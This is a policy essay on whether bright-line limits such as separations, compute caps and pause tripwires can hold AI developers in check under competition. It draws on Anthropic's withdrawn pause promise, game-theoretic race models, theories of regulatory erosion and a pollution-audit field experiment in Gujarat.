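# Can Bright-Line Limits Constrain AI Developers Under Competitive Pressure?

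## Separations, caps and tripwires for AI developers

Bright-line limits on AI developers are fixed restrictions on the risks these companies may take: a ban on running two kinds of business together, a ceiling on some number, or a condition that forces a halt. The question is whether such limits still constrain the companies when they compete for revenue and position. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards lagged behind what its models could do. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company's main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, and that a company slowing down alone would fall behind.

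### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish bright-line rules from standards. A bright-line rule is one whose breach anyone can see from a stated fact or number, with little room for judgment. If the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour, a radar reading of 60 is enough to show that a driver has broken it. A standard sets a requirement in general terms, such as "reasonable" or "sufficient", which somebody has to judge case by case. "Drive safely" is a standard. Driving at 60 on an empty road at noon may be safe, while driving at 40 in fog outside a school may not be, so a court has to know the conditions before it can decide.

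The usual starting point for choosing between rules and standards is an economic argument in *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) about when the work of deciding what the law requires is done. Legislators who write a rule do that work in advance, so rules typically take more effort to create. Under a standard, the work comes later and is repeated, because people must interpret the standard before they act and a court or agency must apply it to what they did. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are also more likely to follow it than to follow a standard whose content a judge will supply only afterwards.

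Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs $10 million to research and draft, a standard costs $1 million, and each application of the standard costs $100,000 more than an application of the rule. The rule costs $9 million more up front, which it recovers after 90 applications. Speed limits govern millions of journeys, so they easily exceed that number. Rules for frontier AI may not, since a handful of companies each release a few major models a year. A standard could well cost less overall.

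Kaplow's comparison, however, treats the cost of compliance as common knowledge. An AI developer knows far better than any regulator what a safeguard or a month's delay would cost it, and a duty to take "reasonable" precautions gives it a reason to overstate the figure. A fixed number leaves less to argue about. Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, so a rule can be long and intricate. Bright-line rules are usually short, and because they are simple, they forbid some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct.

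### Three kinds of limit

Structural separation bars a company, or a single unit of it, from carrying on two specified activities together. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, for instance, kept American deposit-taking banks out of most securities business. An AI version might forbid a company from both renting out computing power and training frontier models, as Google does, or forbid a company that rents out computing power from owning part of one that trains such models. Such a ban would disrupt existing ties. Google and Amazon are both shareholders, suppliers and resellers of Anthropic, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out.

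A hard cap is a numerical limit that a company may not exceed for any reason. Bank regulators impose one when they limit how much a bank may borrow for each dollar of its own capital. The obvious candidate in AI is a limit on the computation used to train a single model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. So far, lawmakers have mostly used such figures as compute thresholds, which a developer may exceed if it accepts extra duties.

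A tripwire is a stated condition that, once met, requires a stated action, such as halting development. For example, several countries let scientists grow a human embryo in the laboratory for 14 days and then require them to stop. Anthropic's original policy contained a tripwire for AI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outruns its ability to comply with its own safety procedures.

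The embryo rule and the Anthropic promise have the same form, but applying the promise takes more judgment. Anyone can count an embryo's age in days, but whether a company's progress has outrun its ability to comply is partly a matter of opinion, and the company holds most of the evidence. A tripwire written as a bright-line rule can therefore work as a standard in practice.

### Who sets the limit, and whether it binds

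A company can revise a limit it sets for itself. Anthropic's policy is a safety framework, the usual name for a developer's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic issued the third version on 24 February 2026 and updated the policy page again on 26 May. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from inside the company, says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. A provision that lets a company relax its own limit in that situation is an escape clause. The essay also concedes that outsiders could easily get the impression that the commitment was unbreakable, and holds Anthropic responsible for that.

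A company can't change a limit set by law without a legislature, regulator or court. The law also covers its competitors, at least those in the same jurisdiction, and someone outside the company can enforce it. Some arrangements combine law and company policy. Anthropic (2026), announcing its new policy, noted that California, New York and the European Union had started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Developers still write much of the content of these frameworks themselves.

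Legal force does not turn a standard into a bright line either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, describes directors' duty under Delaware law to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Directors could defend very different decisions as a fair balance.

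It also matters whether a limit is binding yet, meaning that it stops a company from doing something it would otherwise do now. A limit of 200 kilometres an hour does not bind a driver whose car can reach only 150. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, mainly against people of modest means seeking chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous content and that the burden on its operations was reasonable. It had left the higher levels largely undefined, came to doubt that one company could meet their requirements alone, and restructured the policy before reaching them. This is decent evidence that a developer will observe a limit when the burden is manageable, but little evidence of what it will do when the burden is heavy.

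### What competition consists of

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete with Meta, xAI and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic had to disclose its finances when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so the sources of competitive pressure are easiest to see in its case.

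NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* put the company's run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, at about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $71 billion a month earlier. Booked revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Revenue depends heavily on new models, and more than 80 percent of it in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, all its models would be in the age group that now brings in less than a fifth of revenue. It would not lose all of the other four-fifths, because many customers simply move to the newest version of Claude, but its old models would have to compete with rivals' new ones. It would also still have to meet its spending commitments, which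 NDTV Profit put at about $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September.

Investors are another source of pressure, though how much they exert is open to dispute. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on its listing, the largest initial public offering in history. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, described the company as asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by contrast, argued that a stronger financial position only strengthened the company's resolve, and promised not to bend to business or political pressure, in a listing-day message that appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on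 AI safety after record IPO*.

The share structure gives Amodei some support. A company that the founders control holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the directors, so new shareholders cannot vote out cautious managers. But they can still sell their shares, and a company with commitments this large may need to raise more money from investors, who will set the terms.

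A developer that delays a release risks falling behind its rivals. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long, and models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Yeni Şafak cited. A four-month pause could use up that lead. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" while rivals without such limits moved ahead, Yeni Şafak reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow development unilaterally and expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

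Rivalry between states adds to this pressure. The Chinese developer Moonshot offers one of its models at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and American developers facing a domestic limit can argue that the limit would hand business, and perhaps the technical lead, to China. In its February announcement, Anthropic said that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety had yet to gain real traction at the US federal level.

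### The case for bright lines, and against

The argument for a bright line starts from the risk that competitive pressure will distort a developer's judgment. In his listing-day message, which Hindustan Times printed, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would spend as much time on training and releasing its models as it needed "to have confidence that they are safe". Anthropic itself judges whether it has met that standard, so no outsider could tell when it had broken the pledge. By contrast, anyone with access to the training records could check a promise never to train a model above a stated amount of computation. A numerical limit would also leave less room for managers who stand to gain from a release to give themselves the benefit of the doubt, which they can do without dishonesty when deciding whether a safeguard is "sufficient".

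The main objection is that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with high-level principles, which lawyers call standards. One of its example principles is "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and one of its example rules would require developers to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know which behaviour would serve the goal. Most real requirements fall between the two, and the right level of detail can differ from one requirement to the next.

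For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulators' own capacity. More rules should follow over time. They rest this advice on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still young.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
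- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- Regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can live with legal uncertainty.

Anyone who disputes the assumptions, they accept, may have reason to prefer more rules.

Anthropic's experience since then supports the assumption that the risks are hard to pin down. The company found its pre-set capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not resolve the matter, in part because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A tripwire needs a measurable condition,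 and nobody could measure the biological risk well enough to use it as one.

The case for principles is weakest on supervision. Without a capable regulator, the developer decides what the principles mean, and Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that its incentives diverge from the public's. If regulatory capacity grows more slowly than the technology, as Anthropic's complaint about slow government action suggests it has in Washington, the advice to start with principles loses much of its support.

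The objection that technological change makes limits outdated also applies unevenly to the three kinds of limit. A rule that names a training method becomes outdated when the method does. A cap on training computation weakens more gradually, as developers learn to get more capability out of the same number of operations. A ban on combining two businesses does not depend on a particular technique, so it may outlast several generations of models, provided that the two businesses remain recognisable.

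### How limits lose their force

Erosion is the loss of a limit's practical force. The term is neutral, since people sometimes weaken a limit because they drew it in the wrong place. Erosion takes seven main forms, which a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour through a village can illustrate.

- Reinterpretation: the sign stays up, but the police decide that 50 refers to a driver's average speed over the whole journey.
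- Exemption: delivery vans obtain a waiver, then taxis, then anyone with an appointment.
- Redefinition: the council changes the number to 70, or redraws the village boundary so that the main road lies outside it.
- Delay: the limit will apply from next January, and each autumn the council moves the date back a year.
- Evasion: drivers obey the sign and switch to a parallel lane that has none, at the same speed and past the same houses.
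- Non-enforcement: the limit remains law, and the police stop issuing fines.
- Repeal: the council takes the sign down. This is the easiest form to see, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise belongs here, whereas reinterpretation and non-enforcement can empty a limit without altering a word of it.

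## Models of why competitors break or weaken limits

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and a limit, such as a cap on training computation, slows both. If both comply, each wins with probability 0.5 and can expect 50. If only one breaks the limit, it wins with probability 0.7 and can expect 70, while its rival can expect 30. If both break it, neither has an advantage, so each can again expect 50.

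Breaking the limit raises a company's chances by 20 percentage points whatever the other company does, from 50% to 70% if the other complies and from 30% to 50% if it doesn't. Each company therefore has a reason to break the limit even if it trusts the other completely. If both break it, their chances are 50% again, but the protection the limit gave is gone.

A penalty's deterrent effect depends on its size multiplied by the probability of detection, and here that product has to exceed 20. The penalty must be above 80 if inspectors catch one violation in four, but only above 25 if they catch four in five, so close inspection can make up for modest fines.

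If the prize grows tenfold to 1,000, a company gains 200 by violating the limit, and if one violation in four is detected, the penalty must exceed 800 to deter it. A fixed fine therefore deters less as the industry grows. At the same detection rate, a fine of 100 is enough when the prize is 100 but not once the prize passes 125. Some AI laws fix a maximum fine, such as the $1 million per violation in California's frontier AI law of 2025. Taking the prize from a violator avoids this problem. A company with a compliant rival would then expect 70% of the prize multiplied by its chance of escaping detection. This is less than the 50% it would expect from complying once the probability of detection passes about 0.29, however large the prize.

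A company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets, which limits how much a fine can deter it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this problem, which lawyers call judgment-proofness, among the distortions that weaken a company's incentive to take care. If a company racing for the prize of 1,000 has assets worth 500, a fine of 800 is in effect a fine of 500, and the company will take the risk.

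A voluntary promise carries no fine, so the threat of reputational damage has to deter a company from breaking it. Customers may leave, staff may resign and regulators may become suspicious. The expected loss must exceed 20 when the prize is 100 and 200 when it is 1,000, but there is no reason to expect the loss to grow in proportion to the prize. A company can also reduce the loss by openly rewriting its promise and explaining why.

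### The race to the precipice

The example assumes that a violator wins 70 percent of the time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out how much risk competing teams would choose to take when caution slows them down.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's own safety level.

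A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When the maximum capability μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival raises its expected utility by s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and the added risk in those cases lowers its expected utility by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n).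 If that formula gives more than 1, the equilibrium is complete safety.

For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of those wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both were completely safe, each would expect 0.5. But a team that alone cut its safety from 1 to 0.8 would win 68 percent of the time and expect 0.54. Its rival would have the same reason to cut, and both would keep cutting until they reached 0.5.

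The table gives the percent chance of disaster in a race in which skill counts for more (μ = 2), using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every column. Going from an enmity of 0.5 to 1 also raises it, except when there are two teams and neither knows any team's capability, because both then choose complete safety at either level of enmity. But a larger field is not always more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so if skill matters enough, a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

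Information also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing has to weigh the average case. In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows its own strength or its rivals'. When enmity and μ are both low, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's strength than to know only their own. Enforcing bright-line limits could therefore add to the danger, because someone has to measure what companies are doing. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping the measurements confidential.

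### What later models change

The Armstrong model has a single winner and no regulator. Its teams earn nothing before the race ends and choose their level of safety only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. Later models relax these assumptions one or two at a time, which changes some of the conclusions.

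*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and observe each other doing so. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper focuses on equilibria in which each firm reacts only to the current state of the race. If the risk of disaster is low, the only such equilibrium is racing. If it is high, the only one is pacing, in which the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

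In that middle range of risk, a limit might need little enforcement. Each firm's best response is to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and publishing a numerical limit could help both firms form that expectation. When risk is low, publishing a limit doesn't help in this way, because a firm would race even if it expected its rival to pause.

When firms can respond to each other, knowing more about a rival helps them make cheating unprofitable, whereas in a race where teams choose only once, it only helps a team decide how much safety to give up. Pacing is therefore harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. AI developers release models repeatedly and follow each other's releases closely, so their situation seems closer to a race in which firms can respond, at least for capabilities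 they have made public.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which three companies choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable during a period of rapid, partly automated progress. Gan estimates how much cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk of catastrophe, would have to fall for a company to accept one more month of delay. If the companies chose a common speed to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. A company racing for its own benefit would demand about 8.3 points.

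Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 come from the ordinary preference for earlier income, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the danger that its speed creates for all three, and 7.5 from the contest for commercial leadership. The size of the last figure partly reflects Gan's choice to set the strength of the contest so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research.

In this model, one company's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule for all three. If one company slows to the speed that would suit the group, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A common rule would lower it to 6 percent, so one company alone achieves about 27 percent of that reduction. A promise by all three to slow down would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. The 75 percent is assumed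 from a published scenario, and Gan presents the results as an illustration. When the assumed risk at full speed is 25 percent, a racing company demands 1.7 points for a month of delay, still about seven times the common figure.

Gan also tested a rule requiring every company to put at least 25 percent of its computing power into safety, instead of 5. Each company responds by raising its research share from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to about 54 percent, but it would have fallen further if the companies had not sped up. The extra computing power comes from serving customers, which earns the companies nothing in this model. Real developers depend on revenue from customers and would have less room to speed up, so the model probably exaggerates this response. The direction is still plausible, because a limit on one activity leaves companies free to compete harder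 in another.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about a single company's restraint. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's summary of the paper, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each company would be worth without it, but they can speed up if it is small. Neither result helps a company whose commitment is not credible.

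### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his collaborators built a family of models to study when promises between competitors can work. The first, *To regulate or not* (2019), divides the race into many rounds. In each round, a developer acts either safely, which costs money and takes more time, or unsafely, which is free. Unlike in the Armstrong model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risks.

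Whether unsafe development is a problem then depends on how likely it is to end in disaster. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. When the probability of disaster is below about 33 percent, developers as a group do better by taking the risk, and they take it. Above about 78 percent, the danger to themselves is enough to make them careful. Between the two figures, the group would do better if all were careful, but each developer does better by cutting corners.

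*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to this race. Before the race starts, two developers may agree to act safely. If one signs and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down in later rounds. A partner that punishes a cheater also loses some speed. A developer that refuses to sign faces no punishment, but developers willing to sign drop their own precautions when they race against it.

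The developers in this model tend to copy whichever strategy is doing better rather than calculate the best one, and Han and his co-authors computed how common each strategy would become in the long run. When the risk was low, developers that openly refused to sign took over. In the lower part of the middle range, most developers signed, kept their word and punished cheats. At higher risks, most acted safely without signing anything. Some developers signed and cheated anyway when punishment did little harm to them compared with the harm to the punisher. Punishing all unsafe conduct, rather than only cheating by signatories, suppressed risk-taking even where taking risks benefited the group.

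In Han and colleagues' model, the developers that keep the promise do so only with partners that make the same promise. This condition helps the system work because a developer can no longer benefit from its rival's caution by refusing to sign. Anthropic's escape clause worked in a similar way. But the model also needs someone to notice a breach and punish it during the race, which an escape clause alone does not provide.

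The case for exempting developers that refuse to sign also assumes that an accident harms only the company that took the risk. If an accident at one company could harm everyone, a developer that refused to sign would endanger those that had signed, and exempting it would be much harder to defend.

### Promises that become costly to keep

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a problem that can arise without any competitor. Suppose a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain. Its best policy is to announce that it will never build flood defences there. But if people build anyway, the houses and their occupants are in danger, and building the defences becomes the better choice. People who expect this will ignore the announcement. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because it is no longer the best choice when the time comes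 to carry it out.

A promise to pause AI development can have the same flaw. Suppose the promise brings a company 10 in trust now, and there is a one-in-five chance that it will have to pause and lose 40. The expected loss is 8, so the promise is worth making even if the company intends to keep it. But if the condition for a pause arrives, the company has already gained the trust, and it would lose 40 by pausing and, say, 15 in reputation by breaking the promise. A company that made the promise sincerely may therefore still break it. If outsiders can foresee this, they have no reason to give the company the 10 in trust.

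Competition strengthens a company's incentive to break a promise to pause, because the company loses more by pausing when its rivals keep going. A safety framework that the company can rewrite lacks both of the usual remedies. One is to make breaking the promise more damaging to the company. The other is to give the decision to someone who doesn't lose by keeping the promise, as countries do when they let an independent central bank set interest rates.

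A company may also drop a promise because it has learned something. Anthropic found that its capability levels were ambiguous, which is a reason to redraw a limit regardless of competition. Its objection to slowing down alone reflects competitive pressure, and a binding promise to pause has to hold under that kind of pressure. Outsiders could more easily tell these two kinds of reasons apart if a company said in advance what evidence would justify a change.

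Governments face the same temptation. A regulator may threaten to shut down a company that breaks the law, but it will be much less willing to do so if hospitals and banks depend on that company's models. Trout describes a related problem, charity hazard, in which the prospect of a government rescue limits a company's potential losses. A smaller penalty that the regulator would impose may deter companies more than an empty threat of a drastic one.

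### How limits weaken after adoption

In the race models, the limit is fixed and the question is whether companies will obey it. Five other accounts, most from finance and public policy, describe how the limit itself changes. They lead to different predictions about, for instance, a law that caps the amount of computation anyone may use to train a model.

George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is now known as regulatory capture. A few companies each have a great deal at stake in a rule, while it affects each voter too little to be worth studying. Stigler tested his theory on a numerical limit, the maximum weight that American states allowed for trucks in the early 1930s, and found that limits tended to be higher in states where farmers used more trucks. If the leading companies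 captured the computation law, its limit would follow their plans, and they might have it set just above what their planned training runs require. Such a limit would not constrain them. Similarly, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds in a formal model that a required minimum below what companies already do leaves their investment unchanged.

Incumbents might want requirements that only they can afford. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention to slow AI development could mainly protect established firms. Industry support for a rule does not prove regulatory capture, though. Companies in a race may favour common rules because these reduce the pressure on each to sacrifice safety, as the University of Chicago explains. Which companies a proposed rule would slow down is better evidence of capture than which companies endorse it.

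Edward Kane, an economist who studied banking, expected companies to escape rules without any help from the regulator. In work that includes *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981), he described a cycle in which the government imposes a restriction, companies find a way around it, the government extends it, and companies start looking again. Companies usually move faster than officials. When American law capped interest on bank deposits, for example, savers moved money into funds the cap did not cover. Developers facing the computation law might train several smaller models and combine them, or spend more computation when a model answers questions than when they train it. On Kane's account, activity should build up just outside the legal limit, and sooner when the limit costs companies more.

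In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), a study of American financial reform, John Coffee described a "regulatory sine curve", in which oversight becomes strict after a crash and relaxes as markets return to normal. In his account, a crisis briefly makes the public attentive enough to overcome industry lobbying. When attention fades, companies still have the money and the motive to seek exemptions, delays and smaller budgets for the regulator. A law limiting computation that was passed after a serious AI accident would then be strongest in its first years. Stigler's theory would fit the facts better if lobbying succeeded equally well no matter how recent the last crisis was.

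A limit can also lose its effect while its wording and enforcement stay the same. Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, called this policy drift. A minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less each year as prices rise, and opponents of a higher wage only have to prevent an update. Better training methods would similarly weaken the computation law by letting developers build more capable models within the limit, while cheaper chips would bring more companies up to it. The law could burden more developers while providing less protection, and be criticized as both too strict and too weak. An automatic review date helps against drift, but it also gives opponents a regular opportunity to argue for removing the limit.

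*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, studies NASA's decisions before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for this damage. The shuttle returned safely each time, and engineers and managers gradually came to accept more damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Most of the people involved believed they were following proper procedure.

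At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a small first overrun of the computation limit, which staff excuse as a measurement error. Nothing bad happens, so the next overrun looks less serious. Normalized deviance should appear as a series of small exceptions, each with its own written justification. It could occur at a company under no commercial pressure, though deadlines would speed it up. Vaughan's method has a weakness: it works backwards from a disaster, so it misses organisations that relaxed a precaution after many safe results and were right that they did not need it.

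Bright lines help against normalized deviance because they make small exceptions conspicuous. But they may do worse than a general standard against avoidance and drift, because companies can see exactly how to avoid a precise boundary, and a numerical limit stays fixed until someone updates it.

### When restraint pays

The race models can fail if caution makes a company more likely to win. In the two-company example, if some customers would buy only from a developer that observes the limit, a lone violator might win with probability 0.45 instead of 0.7. A company with a compliant rival would then do 5 worse by violating the limit than by observing it, and the limit would hold without any penalty.

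How far this applies depends on who an accident would harm. Trout argues that market forces already encourage care when a product might injure the people who buy it. A bank choosing a model has good reason to care if it leaks account details. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for protection against a biological attack that might harm millions of strangers, and frontier developers' tripwires are largely about dangers of that kind. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly after it openly withdrew its promise to pause, which is weak evidence for the same point. Any customers it lost were too few to stop that growth, but nobody can observe what its revenue would have been had it kept the promise.

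The advantage from cheating may also be smaller or shorter than the models assume. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads gained by dropping safeguards disappear within months, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri writes mainly about rivalry between states, but the argument also applies to companies. If a violator's chance of winning rose only to 0.55, violating would gain 5 instead of 20, and if one violation in four were detected, a penalty above 20 would be enough to deter it. But a brief lead can still be valuable in an industry where most revenue comes from recent models, and when rivals catch up quickly, a company that pauses soon loses its position.

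Companies sometimes prefer to let a rival release first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding when to release a technology that might be unsafe. The first to release gains market share, but its experience also shows the other firm whether the technology is safe. When early release brings a large advantage and the firms can learn most of what they need from their own tests, both may release too soon. When their own tests are poor and their technologies are similar, each may wait for the other to experiment, even if their joint profits would be higher with both products on the market. A limit on release would add little when both firms are already waiting. This result depends on firms being able to withdraw a product that proves unsafe, which a developer cannot do once it has published a model for anyone to download.

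A disaster at one developer could damage the whole industry, as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did in 1979. Trout treats this as a collective action problem. The two-company example shows why if each violation also adds a probability q of an accident in which both companies lose 100. Violating still gains a company 20 in market position, but the added risk lowers its own expected payoff by 100 × q, so it will violate whenever q is below 0.2. At q = 0.1, a company whose rival violates can expect 20 if it complies and 30 if it violates. Both violate and can expect 30 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had complied. Without a rule, fear of an accident deters them only when q is above 0.2.

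That agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that high risk can produce restraint and low risk does not. In other models, restraint is less likely even when the risk is severe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that with enough competitors, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so each may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that under standard investment theory, firms should delay when a mistake would be very costly, but argues that this does not hold when the winner takes everything and coming second seems intolerable.

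*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so holding back can be in a competitor's own interest. On that view, the two-company example wrongly treats the rival's choice as fixed.

Managers' beliefs about q matter as much as its true value. If q is 0.25 but they think it is 0.1, they will violate the limit. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-funded start-ups, and the companies leading a race are likely to include some that underestimated its dangers.

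## Experiments and statistical studies of limits under competition

Nobody has randomly imposed limits on some AI developers, but researchers have measured how garages, credit rating agencies, banks and polluting factories respond to limits, and how competition changes their response. Most of these studies cover hundreds or thousands of firms, so they can separate the effect of a rule or a rival from the quirks of one company.

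### The Gujarat audit experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat sets numerical limits on industrial pollution, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in the gas from a plant's boiler. This limit is a bright line, but someone has to measure whether a plant exceeds it. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid the private firm that carried it out.

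Under the system's rules, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. With fees this low, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

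*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors would report more honestly if their income no longer depended on the plant they audited. Working with Gujarat's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new audit system for two years. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

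Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

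Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7 percent of dust readings at these plants as over the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent over it. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, so the plants appeared to comply without the readings being suspiciously low. The table gives the percentage of dust readings that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

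| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73 | 19 |
| The researchers | 39 | 14 |

Across all pollutants, auditors working for the plants falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system lowered that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but auditors still falsely reported roughly one reading in twenty as compliant.

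Some audit firms, 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. Duflo and her co-authors compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid it. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

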